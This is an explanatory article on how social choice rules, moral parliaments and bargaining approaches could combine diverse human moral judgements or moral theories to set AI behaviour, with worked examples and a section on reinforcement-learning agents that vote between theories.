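# Combining Diverse Human Moral Judgements to Set AI Behaviour: Parliaments, Votes and Deliberation

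## What it means to combine moral judgements for an AI system

Combining moral judgements for an AI system means taking the views of many people, or of several moral theories, on how the system should act and using a fixed procedure to turn them into one way of acting. Even ordinary requests can require this. Suppose a user types "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" into a chatbot. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study at the AI company OpenAI, asked about a thousand people from 19 countries what a good answer to prompts like this one should do and avoid. Two criteria that got positive ratings were to stick to the economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary, and to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. A third criterion was to explain the Islamic context. No answer can meet all three, because the first rules out material that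 the other two require.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns such judgements into one decision or ranking. Social choice theory, the study of these rules, dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and took its modern form with the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. Much of what they found also applies to governing AI systems.

### Four choices

Designers who combine people's moral judgements to guide an AI system must choose whose judgements count, what to ask those people, how to combine the answers, and how the result changes what the system does. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the first three choices standing, measurement and aggregation. He argues that designers cannot leave these three to the AI, because any process for settling them already needs some voters and some rule. For example, women in the United States first got the vote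 when men voted to give it to them.

In practice, recruitment determines much of who has standing. The people who judged the polygyny prompt had to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Baum worries more about children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), future generations and animals, whom recruiters tend to miss altogether. A self-driving car that learns its driving style only from its passengers may well go faster and pollute more than people outside the car would like.

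Measurement matters because people don't hold one consistent set of moral views. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy, and the designers of either could claim to have captured her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies on how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates range from −6%, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains count for nothing. He attributes much of that range to differences in method.

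Choosing how to combine people's answers means deciding how much the number of people behind each one should count. In one of the scores that Hitzig and colleagues built, a chatbot's answer earns points for each criterion it satisfies, and the points equal the criterion's average rating (from −10 to 10) times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. So a criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 on average counts as much as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10, since 5 × 2 = 10 × 1. If the score added up the ratings instead, the sixteen would outweigh the one by 80 to 10. The fourth root is a reasonable compromise, though Hitzig and colleagues say other methods may be better. Sometimes nobody makes this decision consciously. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, developers fit a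 single scoring model to raters who may disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that fitting the model then amounts to aggregating the raters' judgements.

Once the judgements are combined, developers have to decide what to do with the result. OpenAI turned its participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, and an internal review adopted some proposals and set others aside. Participants in such an arrangement have only an advisory role. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes more direct uses of the result. Developers could use the combined ratings as the reward in training. Or the system could simulate a vote on each request by generating many candidate answers,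 predicting how a representative sample of people would rate each one, and returning the winner. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) considers earlier decisions in which the public could have a say, such as what training data to use, how to label it, and whether to build the system at all.

All four choices are moral ones, so holding a vote may not remove the need for moral philosophy. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that pooling human preferences only relocates the moral decisions, often to places where they are hard to see. (This is Kevin Baum; Seth Baum wrote the 2020 paper.) Their argument seems right, but it is a stronger objection to hidden rules than to voting. A team that writes its own values into a system also decides whose views count, and usually publishes less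 about that decision.

### Many people, or one agent in doubt

The same arithmetic can be used when a single agent is unsure which moral theory is correct. The agent might have a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another. One proposal, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), is to score each option by every theory, weight each score by the agent's credence in that theory, and pick the option with the highest average.

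EC(*a*) = Σᵢ pᵢ · vᵢ(*a*)

Here pᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and vᵢ(*a*) is the score that theory gives option *a*. Baum and Slavkovik use a more general version that also averages over uncertainty about the facts. If groups of people replace the theories, and their shares of the population replace the credences, the formula gives the average benefit across the population.

Voting rules carry over too. Some moral theories only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another, so there are no values to average. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes treating each theory's ranking as a vote, weighted by credence in that theory. He favours the Borda count, mainly because it satisfies a condition he calls Updating Consistency, which requires that greater credence in a theory never make the result worse according to that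 theory. Few voting rules satisfy it. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a similar condition for human voters, the participation axiom, which requires that voting never leave a voter worse off than abstaining.

The two conditions are formally similar, but the reasons for them differ. A person whom the procedure harms or ignores has a complaint, while a theory does not, and if the result moves the wrong way as credence in a theory rises, the fault is in the agent's reasoning. Equal weights are the natural default among people (social choice theorists call the requirement anonymity), though Conitzer and colleagues wonder whether experienced raters should count for more, and Bachmann and colleagues note that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally. Among theories, equal weights would defeat the purpose, which is to reflect that the agent finds some more plausible than others.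 People can also lie about their preferences, a problem that arises with theories only if somebody appoints delegates to bargain on their behalf, as in a moral parliament.

The procedural reason for asking many people is that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. Baum also lists a "wise crowd" reason, that many people may get closer to the right answer than one. This is a middle case, because someone who relies on it asks many people but treats each judgement as evidence, much as an uncertain agent would. However, judging which answer is closer to right requires a standard that the crowd did not supply, and the procedural reason was attractive because it avoided such standards.

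### The voting rules, and one set of ballots

The rules in this table need only rankings, or in the case of approval voting a list of acceptable options.

| Rule | Which option wins | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The one that most voters put first | |
| Instant run-off | The last one left after repeatedly striking out the option with the fewest first places and passing its ballots to their next choice | |
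| Approval voting | The one that most voters approve of, where each may approve of several | |
| Borda count | The one with the most points, at one point for each option below it on each ballot | B(*a*) = Σᵢ (number of options below *a* on ballot *i*) |
| Condorcet winner | The one that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes | N(*a*,*b*) > N(*b*,*a*) for every other *b* |

N(*a*,*b*) is the number of voters who rank *a* above *b*. Being a Condorcet winner is a property of an option, and some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner.

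Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the polygyny request. Answer A gives only the economic advantages. Answer B leads with the harm to women. Answer C gives the advantages and then mentions the effects on gender equality.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A wins with 40 first places against 35 for B and 25 for C, although 60 people put A last. Under instant run-off, C drops out first, its 25 ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. The Borda count gives A 80 points (40 × 2), B 95 (35 × 2 + 25) and C 125 (25 × 2 + 40 + 35), so C wins. C is also the Condorcet winner, because it beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35 in head-to-head votes. With the same ballots, each of the three answers wins under some respectable rule.

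Approval voting can by itself elect any of the three, because the outcome depends on where people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable as well as on their rankings. If everyone approves only of their favourite, A wins. If everyone approves of their top two, C wins with 100 approvals. If the 25 approve of both C and B while everybody else approves only of their favourite, B wins with 60.

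For this electorate, C is probably the right answer, and plurality and instant run-off probably gave the wrong result. But Halpern and colleagues report a long-standing complaint that the Borda count rewards broad, middling acceptability, so it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Rules that use the size of the benefit

Rankings leave out how much is at stake for each voter, but welfare rules include it. They use a number u_g(*a*) for the benefit that option *a* brings to group *g*, and a weight w_g for the group's size. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the largest total benefit, the Nash product picks the one with the largest product of benefits, and the maximin rule picks the one whose worst-off group does best. In this made-up case, two groups of equal size (each with weight 1) face three options, with the benefits to each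 group in brackets.

| Rule | Formula to maximise | X (10, 1) | Y (7, 3) | Z (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Σ w_g · u_g(*a*) | **11** | 10 | 8 |
| Nash product | Π u_g(*a*)^w_g | 10 | **21** | 16 |
| Maximin | smallest u_g(*a*) | 1 | 3 | **4** |

Again, each option wins once. The Nash product lies between the other two. It lets one group's gain offset another's loss, but the gain needed grows steeply as the losing group's benefit approaches zero.

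These rules depend on measurements that are hard to obtain. Suppose the second group had reported its benefits on a scale ten times as long, so that the options read (10, 10), (7, 30) and (4, 40). The utilitarian sum now picks Z and maximin picks X, the reverse of their earlier choices, though nobody's situation has changed. The Nash product still picks Y, because stretching one group's scale multiplies every product by the same factor. However, it needs an agreed baseline from which to count each group's benefit.

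### What no voting rule can do

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take in rankings and put out a collective ranking. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and the rule has to meet these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that the voters might hand in.
- Its output is a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter ranks *a* above *b*, so does the output.
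- Whether the output has *a* above *b* depends only on how voters rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all of them: there is one voter whose preferences the output follows whatever the others think.

The ban on cycles is a real constraint because majority voting can produce them. If one person ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give a 23-voter example of such a cycle. The Borda count elects C, instant run-off elects A, and ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B.

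Independence is the condition that voting theorists usually relax, and the 100 ballots show how plurality violates it. If six of the 25 people who rank C first move B to the top, B overtakes A by 41 first places to 40, even though none of the six has changed their mind about A against B.

Those six people also have a motive for making the change even if they still think C is best, since they prefer B to A. This is strategic voting, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that it is nearly unavoidable. Take any rule that picks a single winner from rankings without using chance, under which at least three options can win and voters may submit any ranking. Either one voter dictates the result, or there is some situation in which a voter gets a better outcome by misreporting her preferences. (Here it takes six voters, but in a closer race one would do.)

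Both theorems have limits that matter for AI. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use rankings, so it does not cover a rule that compares how much each person benefits, though such a rule needs a way to make those comparisons. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. If the group takes the mean, she can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports. The median is safe from manipulation as long as each rater only wants the group's figure to be near her own. That is plausible for a rating scale, but much less so for a choice among three quite different answers.

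### Extreme action and fanaticism

An action is extreme if it is barely tolerable under some represented view and was chosen although an option acceptable under every view was available. Plurality's choice of A may be extreme, depending on whether the 60 people who put A last find it offensive or merely a bit thin, which their rankings don't show. Majority rule doesn't prevent extreme actions, because 51 voters can impose something that the other 49 can hardly bear when everyone could have lived with a milder option. Pareto efficiency, the requirement never to pick an option when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, doesn't prevent them either. As Bachmann and colleagues remark, an outcome that is ideal for one party and terrible for all the others can meet this requirement.

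Fanaticism occurs when a view with little support controls a decision because the stakes are enormous on that view. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule most vulnerable to it. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in a theory on which some action is worth 10, and 0.01 in a theory on which it is worth −1,000,000, while doing nothing is worth 0 on both. The expected value of the action is 9.9 − 10,000, or about −9,990, so under MEC the agent must do nothing, despite its 99% credence in a theory that favours acting. When an AI combines the views of different people, the problem comes from what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. Baum imagines one person who believes that heavy pollution is absolutely forbidden and another who believes the same about restricting how people drive. An AI that measured the strength of these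 views might get two infinite values with opposite signs, whose sum is undefined. Designers can cap the numbers, but then they misrepresent what the two people believe.

The dangers are separate, because a comfortable majority can choose an extreme action without any fanatics among its members. They also favour different rules. A Borda count completely blocks this kind of fanaticism, since with three options no ballot can put more than two points between any pair of them. But the same limit prevents a small group facing a real catastrophe from expressing how severe it is. The utilitarian sum takes that severity into account, but it is also swayed by exaggerated claims of catastrophe.

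## The moral parliament and its case for compromise

Nick Bostrom thought of the moral parliament in 2006 as a way for someone to decide what to do when she is unsure which moral theory is correct. He developed it with Toby Ord and first described it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009). In this imaginary parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person should do whatever they decide. For example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of everyone's happiness, would live selfishly on the whole. But she might give part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other questions to get their way on that one.

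Bostrom called this a metaphor and admitted that it left much unspecified. Twelve years later, Newberry and Ord (2021) supplied most of the missing rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

### How the parliament decides

For a parliament of 100, their preferred version works like this:

1. Each theory gets one delegate for every percentage point of the agent's credence in it.
2. The delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back something that both sides can accept.
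3. Each delegate votes for one option, in the belief that a lottery will follow in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This is proportional chances voting.
4. There is no lottery. The option with the most votes wins.

The third step is meant to make the delegates bargain. Under an ordinary majority vote, a party with 51 of 100 votes doesn't need to offer the other 49 anything. If a lottery decides, those 49 votes give a 49% chance of an outcome that the larger party may hate, so it has reason to bargain for even a single vote. The fourth step, which Bostrom had already included, prevents the agent from acting on an option with hardly any support just because the lottery picked it.

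### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord compare the parliament with its rivals in a case they call Kira's Dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of humans. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but gives clams negligible weight, while Animal Welfare counts all animals. No Pork is an absolute ban on eating pork. On the three welfare views, only the best option is permissible.

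| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Total credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

The simplest approach, My Favourite Theory (MFT), is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence, so Kira orders the pork pie. It's easy to apply, but the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant has 9%, so under MFT they should follow egoism, even when the act it recommends is wrong according to all ten variants.

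My Favourite Option (MFO) avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine. The probabilities of the ten utilitarian variants would add up. However, MFO ignores how much is at stake. On Human Welfare, Kira's choice only affects how nice the meal is, while on Animal Welfare, two of the three dishes involve killing creatures that matter.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) does take the stakes into account. The example gives no scores, but Newberry and Ord think MEC would plausibly favour the curry. To see why, suppose the linguine is better than the curry by 1 point on Human Welfare and on Vertebrate Welfare, and worse by *h* points on Animal Welfare, while No Pork is indifferent. The linguine's expected choiceworthiness then exceeds the curry's by 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1*h*, so the curry wins if *h* is more than 7. Killing a plateful of clams seems likely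 to be at least that bad, if clams count at all. But this calculation assumes that a point on one theory is worth as much as a point on another, and philosophers have no widely accepted way of establishing that. Some doubt that such comparisons are possible even in principle.

In the parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates oppose the pork pie, the 10 from Animal Welfare also oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord conclude that the curry would most plausibly win, but the 40 Human Welfare delegates rank it last, and if dinner is the only thing on the agenda, the others can't offer them much for voting for it. A deal on the linguine is easier. The 20 No Pork delegates, who would accept either of the other dishes, could promise to vote for linguine instead of curry if 15 Human Welfare delegates switched to it from the pork pie. If the three dishes are about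 equally spaced in value for Human Welfare, both groups gain, and the linguine gets 65 votes. For the curry to win, the agenda seems to need other issues on which the Animal Welfare delegates can give something up.

All three rivals can also be redescribed as parliaments with the same delegates and different rules, as Newberry and Ord point out.

| Approach | Rule of the parliament | Kira's order |
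|---|---|---|
| MFT | The largest party decides everything | Pork pie |
| MFO | Approval voting, with no deals and no strategic votes | Linguine |
| MEC | Each delegate honestly scores every option, and the highest total wins | Probably curry |
| Newberry and Ord's version | Bargaining, then a vote as if by lottery | Curry, on their reading |

Redescribing the approaches as parliaments shows what each assumes. MFT has to sort delegates into parties, which raises the problem of counting theories again. MEC needs rules for how delegates score options, and these rules settle the disputed comparisons between theories. Delegates might report on some common scale, or each might have to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1. So "the moral parliament" names a family of methods, and choosing among them is a large part of the task. Newberry and Ord worry that specifying the ideal parliament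 may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

### Why a weighted sum favours extremes

Since MEC and the parliament may both choose the curry, Newberry and Ord need another case to show that the parliament handles compromise better. They imagine an agent who is torn between two theories and has two options, each excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other. Many people feel that neither option is acceptable, and that anything reasonably good on both theories would be better. The numbers below fit this case and add a third option.

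| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average, equal credences | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 | **5.5** | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | **25** |

No other weighting makes C the best under MEC. If *p* is the credence in Theory 1, A scores 1 + 9*p* and B scores 10 − 9*p*, so one of them always scores at least 5.5, while C always scores 5. Rescaling a theory's scores doesn't help, because it has the same effect as changing the weights. In a graph with one theory's scores on each axis, options with equal scores under MEC lie on a straight line, and C is below the line that joins A to B. A compromise at (6, 6) would lie above that line, but it would be best under MEC only if *p* is between 0.44 and 0.56. The Nash product, with the credences as exponents, has curved contours. With scores measured from zero, it ranks (5, 5) above A and B if *p* is between about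 0.30 and 0.70, and (6, 6) above them if *p* is between about 0.22 and 0.78.

The parliament reaches (6, 6) by bargaining. Suppose Theory 1 has 70 delegates and Theory 2 has 30. If they all vote for their favourites, they expect a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, which is worth 7.3 on Theory 1 and 3.7 on Theory 2. If 30 delegates from each theory vote for the compromise instead, they expect a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of (6, 6), which is worth 7.6 and 4.0. Both sides gain, so they agree, and the compromise wins by 60 votes to 40, whereas MEC would have chosen A.

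But no such deal exists for (5, 5). With 50 delegates on each side, an even lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to both, so neither side has a reason to accept 5. The Nash product gives the same result once lotteries count as options, because 5.5 × 5.5 is 30.25 and 5 × 5 is only 25. So the parliament is better than MEC at finding good compromises, but it may still pass over a mediocre one and choose an extreme action. One could reply that "barely conscionable" means something worse than a low score, and that delegates would give up a lot to avoid any risk of it. That may be right, but then its score should have been lower than 1.

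### A fixed number of delegates

The parliament has a simpler defence against fanaticism, because only the agent's credence in a theory determines how many votes it gets. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Under MEC, someone with very little credence in this theory might have to arrange her whole life around insects. In a parliament, a theory with 1% credence has one delegate, whose vote carries the same weight whether the theory puts the harm at a million or a billion. The delegate can still concentrate her bargaining on whatever matters most to her, as Bostrom's utilitarians did, but she has to give up something else in return.

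The drawback is that trades are the parliament's only way to reflect that a decision matters more on one theory than on another. Without trades, it is as prone to cycles as any majority vote. When there are only two options, there is nothing to bargain over, so three theories with equal credence could lead the parliament to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major theoretical defect, one that MFO shares.

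Making decisions separately can also produce a combined outcome that every theory condemns. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1m either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but giving to reduce extinction risk matters far more. Under common-sense morality, giving to the homeless is slightly better, but not killing matters far more. In each cell, the utilitarian score comes first.

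| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny takes the two decisions together, the obvious bargain is to let the two die and fund the extinction work. Taken separately, each decision is a deadlock between equal theories with no middle option. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining rule, she then tosses a fair coin for each, with a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and supports the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories. Newberry and Ord's parliament can run into the same problem, because neither party can concede the decision it cares less about in return for the other.

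Bundling every decision the agent would ever make into one meeting of the parliament would solve this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense, and convening the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options. This is workable, but the answer then depends on how somebody draws up the agenda. MEC largely avoids the problem because it gives Jenny the same advice whether she considers the two issues singly or together, as long as every theory treats them as separable.

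Newberry and Ord argue that some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism. They rely on a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) introduces with a story about the devil. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability below one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

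Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of a big enough prize.
- It is timid, and at some point lets a tiny loss of probability outweigh any increase in the prize, however large.
- It is non-transitive, so one option can be better than a second and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

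Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility must herself be reckless if she has any credence in a reckless theory, which is a difficulty for MEC. The parliament accepts intransitivity instead. MEC's difficulty makes this defect easier to excuse, but the theorem is about gambles with ordinary probabilities, and Newberry and Ord extend it to moral theories by analogy. They also mention that a timid approach to moral uncertainty might be worth exploring.

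### What the delegates don't know

The delegates in the example above made their deal because they were wrong about the voting rule. Theory 1's 70 delegates valued the deal at 7.6 and got 6. If they had known that the option with the most votes would win, they would have voted for A and got 10. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real legislators would see through such a deception over time, but argue that the delegates are imaginary, so the agent can stipulate that they don't know the real rule. Newberry and Ord would allow a similar stipulation to stop delegates from misrepresenting their preferences.

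This is legitimate in a thought experiment, but it weakens the justification for the outcome, because one can no longer say that well-informed representatives of each theory would have agreed to it. It also protects minorities only when a compromise is available. With only two options and nothing to trade, the delegates vote for the one they prefer and the larger side always wins, as under MFO.

### Bargaining without a vote

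Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep the bargaining and drop the vote. Their rule is to choose the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises this version of the Nash product:

Πᵢ (uᵢ(*a*) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(*a*) is the score of option *a* on theory *i*, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is its score for the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. The rule doesn't require comparing scores between theories, and dividing a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original's. The disagreement point is harder to justify, because theories don't really negotiate and so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. One could use the worst available score on each theory, a lottery in which each theory's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, or the result of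 doing nothing.

This choice can reintroduce fanaticism. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in a theory that scores an ordinary life 1 and a life devoted to insects 0, and 1% credence in a theory that reverses those scores. If failed talks would score −1,000 on the first theory and −0.1 on the second, the rule selects the life devoted to insects, because the first theory's representative would lose so much if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this, and say it is unclear whether real cases meet it.

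Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a more natural disagreement point. In their "moral marketplace", each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and spends that share as it likes if there's no deal. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming children does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. Under MEC, she should give everything to deworming. In the marketplace, 60% goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, and many donors split their giving in roughly this way. The representatives make deals when splitting would be wasteful. If two representatives have equal shares, and one wants to fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, their spending would cancel out, so both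 do better by paying for malaria nets.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own rule also splits a donation in simple cases, but they don't count this in its favour. Under the rule, tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole sum to one charity is just as good, because the rule protects each theory's average score rather than the actual outcome. People who want to split their donations would probably disagree, which suggests that the rule supports splitting for a different reason from theirs.

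The rival they take most seriously is a version of MEC that first rescales every theory's scores to have the same spread, so that no theory gains influence by using bigger numbers. Another of their examples shows that this version also has a weakness. Abdullah has to choose among grant applications and has, say, equal credence in a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

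| Application | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

If each theory's scores for the first three proposals run from 0 to 1, eradication wins with a total of 1.4, against 1 for each of the others. Adding the rat proposal, which nobody would fund, changes the winner. The first theory's scale has to stretch down to −50, which shrinks its differences among the other proposals, and cash wins by 1.86 to 1.83. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose measuring the spread only over options that no alternative beats on every theory. The bargaining rule needs a similar precaution if its disagreement point depends on the worst available scores.

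In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of the coin toss and Jenny's problem. They considered fanaticism the most plausible reason to resist this conclusion. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more neutral and leaves open which of the two is better.

### When the delegates stand for people

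The parliament models one person's moral doubt, but as Barrett and Schmidt observe in *Moral uncertainty and public justification* (2024), people also have to act politically when they disagree about morality. Using the parliament for an AI system that serves many people changes several of the arguments.

Real participants would find out how votes are counted. The designers could hold a genuine lottery, which keeps everyone's reason to bargain, but then the 1% of voters who refuse to give up a view would decide about 10,000 of every million requests. Or the designers could announce that the option with the most votes wins, but then 70 voters who agree would have no need to compromise with the other 30.

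The disagreement point also becomes a real outcome when the participants are people rather than moral theories. If they can't agree, the developer will presumably ship some default behaviour, and those who can live with it will bargain from a stronger position than those it harms. That advantage would be only a technical problem between theories, but it is unfair between people, so whoever chooses the default has to take it into account.

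But the case for compromise is stronger among people than within a single agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can reasonably doubt whether one agent should sacrifice expected value just so that each theory gets something, but when people disagree, those who get nothing have a complaint. People who pay into a common fund may also literally own shares of it, whereas in Jane's case the shares are a fiction. Intransitive choices are perhaps less embarrassing for a group too, because it has no single mind to contradict itself. Jenny's problem remains, however. If an AI system settled each request by a separate vote, people could never give way on requests they hardly care about in exchange for the ones they care about most. To allow such trades, the designers would have to let people bargain over policies that cover many requests at once.

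## Learning agents that vote between moral theories

Claims about what a moral parliament would decide are partly guesswork, because its delegates are imaginary. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) replaced the delegates with software and ran the parliament. Others had suggested that machines should act under moral uncertainty, but this was the first detailed attempt to build voting between theories into a learning agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gets a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible.

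### From scores to votes

Ecoffet and Lehman's agent has a separate reward for each moral theory. Wᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score on theory *i* when action *a* turns situation *s* into situation *s′*. To compare actions, the agent estimates the total that each would bring on each theory:

Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) = expected sum of Wᵢ over the rest of the run, if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its actual policy

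Each theory's scores need to be based on the agent's actual policy, meaning what it would in fact do in later steps. In one test, the agent can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it must first lie to a guard who protects him. Utilitarianism counts only the amount of harm, so it gives the lie itself no weight. Deontology judges actions by rules, and counts the lie as bad and the push as much worse. Standard methods compute the utilitarian score for lying as if the push were sure to follow, which makes the utilitarian vote for the lie too strong. Deontology then outvotes utilitarianism on the push, so the agent has lied without stopping the trolley. This happened often in the experiment, but became rare once the scores were based on the agent's actual policy.

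Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would be easy here, since the agent could train on the credence-weighted sum of the theories' rewards. But someone specifying a deontological theory could score a forbidden act at −1 or at −10, and under MEC that choice of unit changes what the agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence, and they offer two rules for this.

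The first is Nash voting:

1. Each theory has a delegate, here a small neural network, and every delegate gets the same budget of votes for the whole run.
2. At each step, the delegates cast as many votes as they like for or against each available action.
3. The agent multiplies each delegate's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total.
4. The votes cast come off the budgets. If a delegate overspends, the agent scales its votes down to what is left, and it has none for the rest of the run.

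The delegates learn by competing with one another. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where no delegate could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets to avoid the old problem of results depending on how theories are counted. Suppose budgets were proportional to credence and casting *n* votes used up *n*² of the budget. Utilitarianism with 60% credence would get √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and beat deontology, which would get √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But if deontology were divided into two variants with 20% credence each, the variants would together get 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and win.

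The second rule, variance voting, leaves no room for strategy. The agent works out the votes directly from the scores, after shifting and rescaling them so that every theory has the same typical spread:

μᵢ(*s*) = average of Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) over the *k* available actions

σᵢ² = average over situations of (1/*k*) Σₐ (Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*))²

chosen action = the *a* with the largest Σᵢ pᵢ · (Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*)) / σᵢ

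Here pᵢ is the credence in theory *i*. The original formula also has a small constant to prevent division by zero. The method is the equal-spread version of MEC that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as the most serious rival to bargaining, extended to agents that make many decisions in a row.

### Trolleys on a grid

The agent acts in a small grid where a trolley rolls towards X people. In the double trolley problem, it can push a large man into the trolley's path, throw a switch that sends the trolley into two people, or do nothing. Under utilitarianism, every person harmed counts, while under this version of deontology, only harm the agent causes counts, and pushing is worse than switching.

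| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose X is 5 and this is the only decision the agent ever faces. The utilitarian scores average −8/3 and the deontological ones −5/3, and σ is about 1.70 for both. Variance voting then gives these votes:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian vote | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
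| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total with credences of 50% and 50% | −0.20 | **0.39** | −0.20 |
| Total with 80% in utilitarianism | **0.51** | 0.39 | −0.90 |

The switch wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. In the experiments, variance voting also picked the switch when the credences were fairly close, and favoured it more as X grew.

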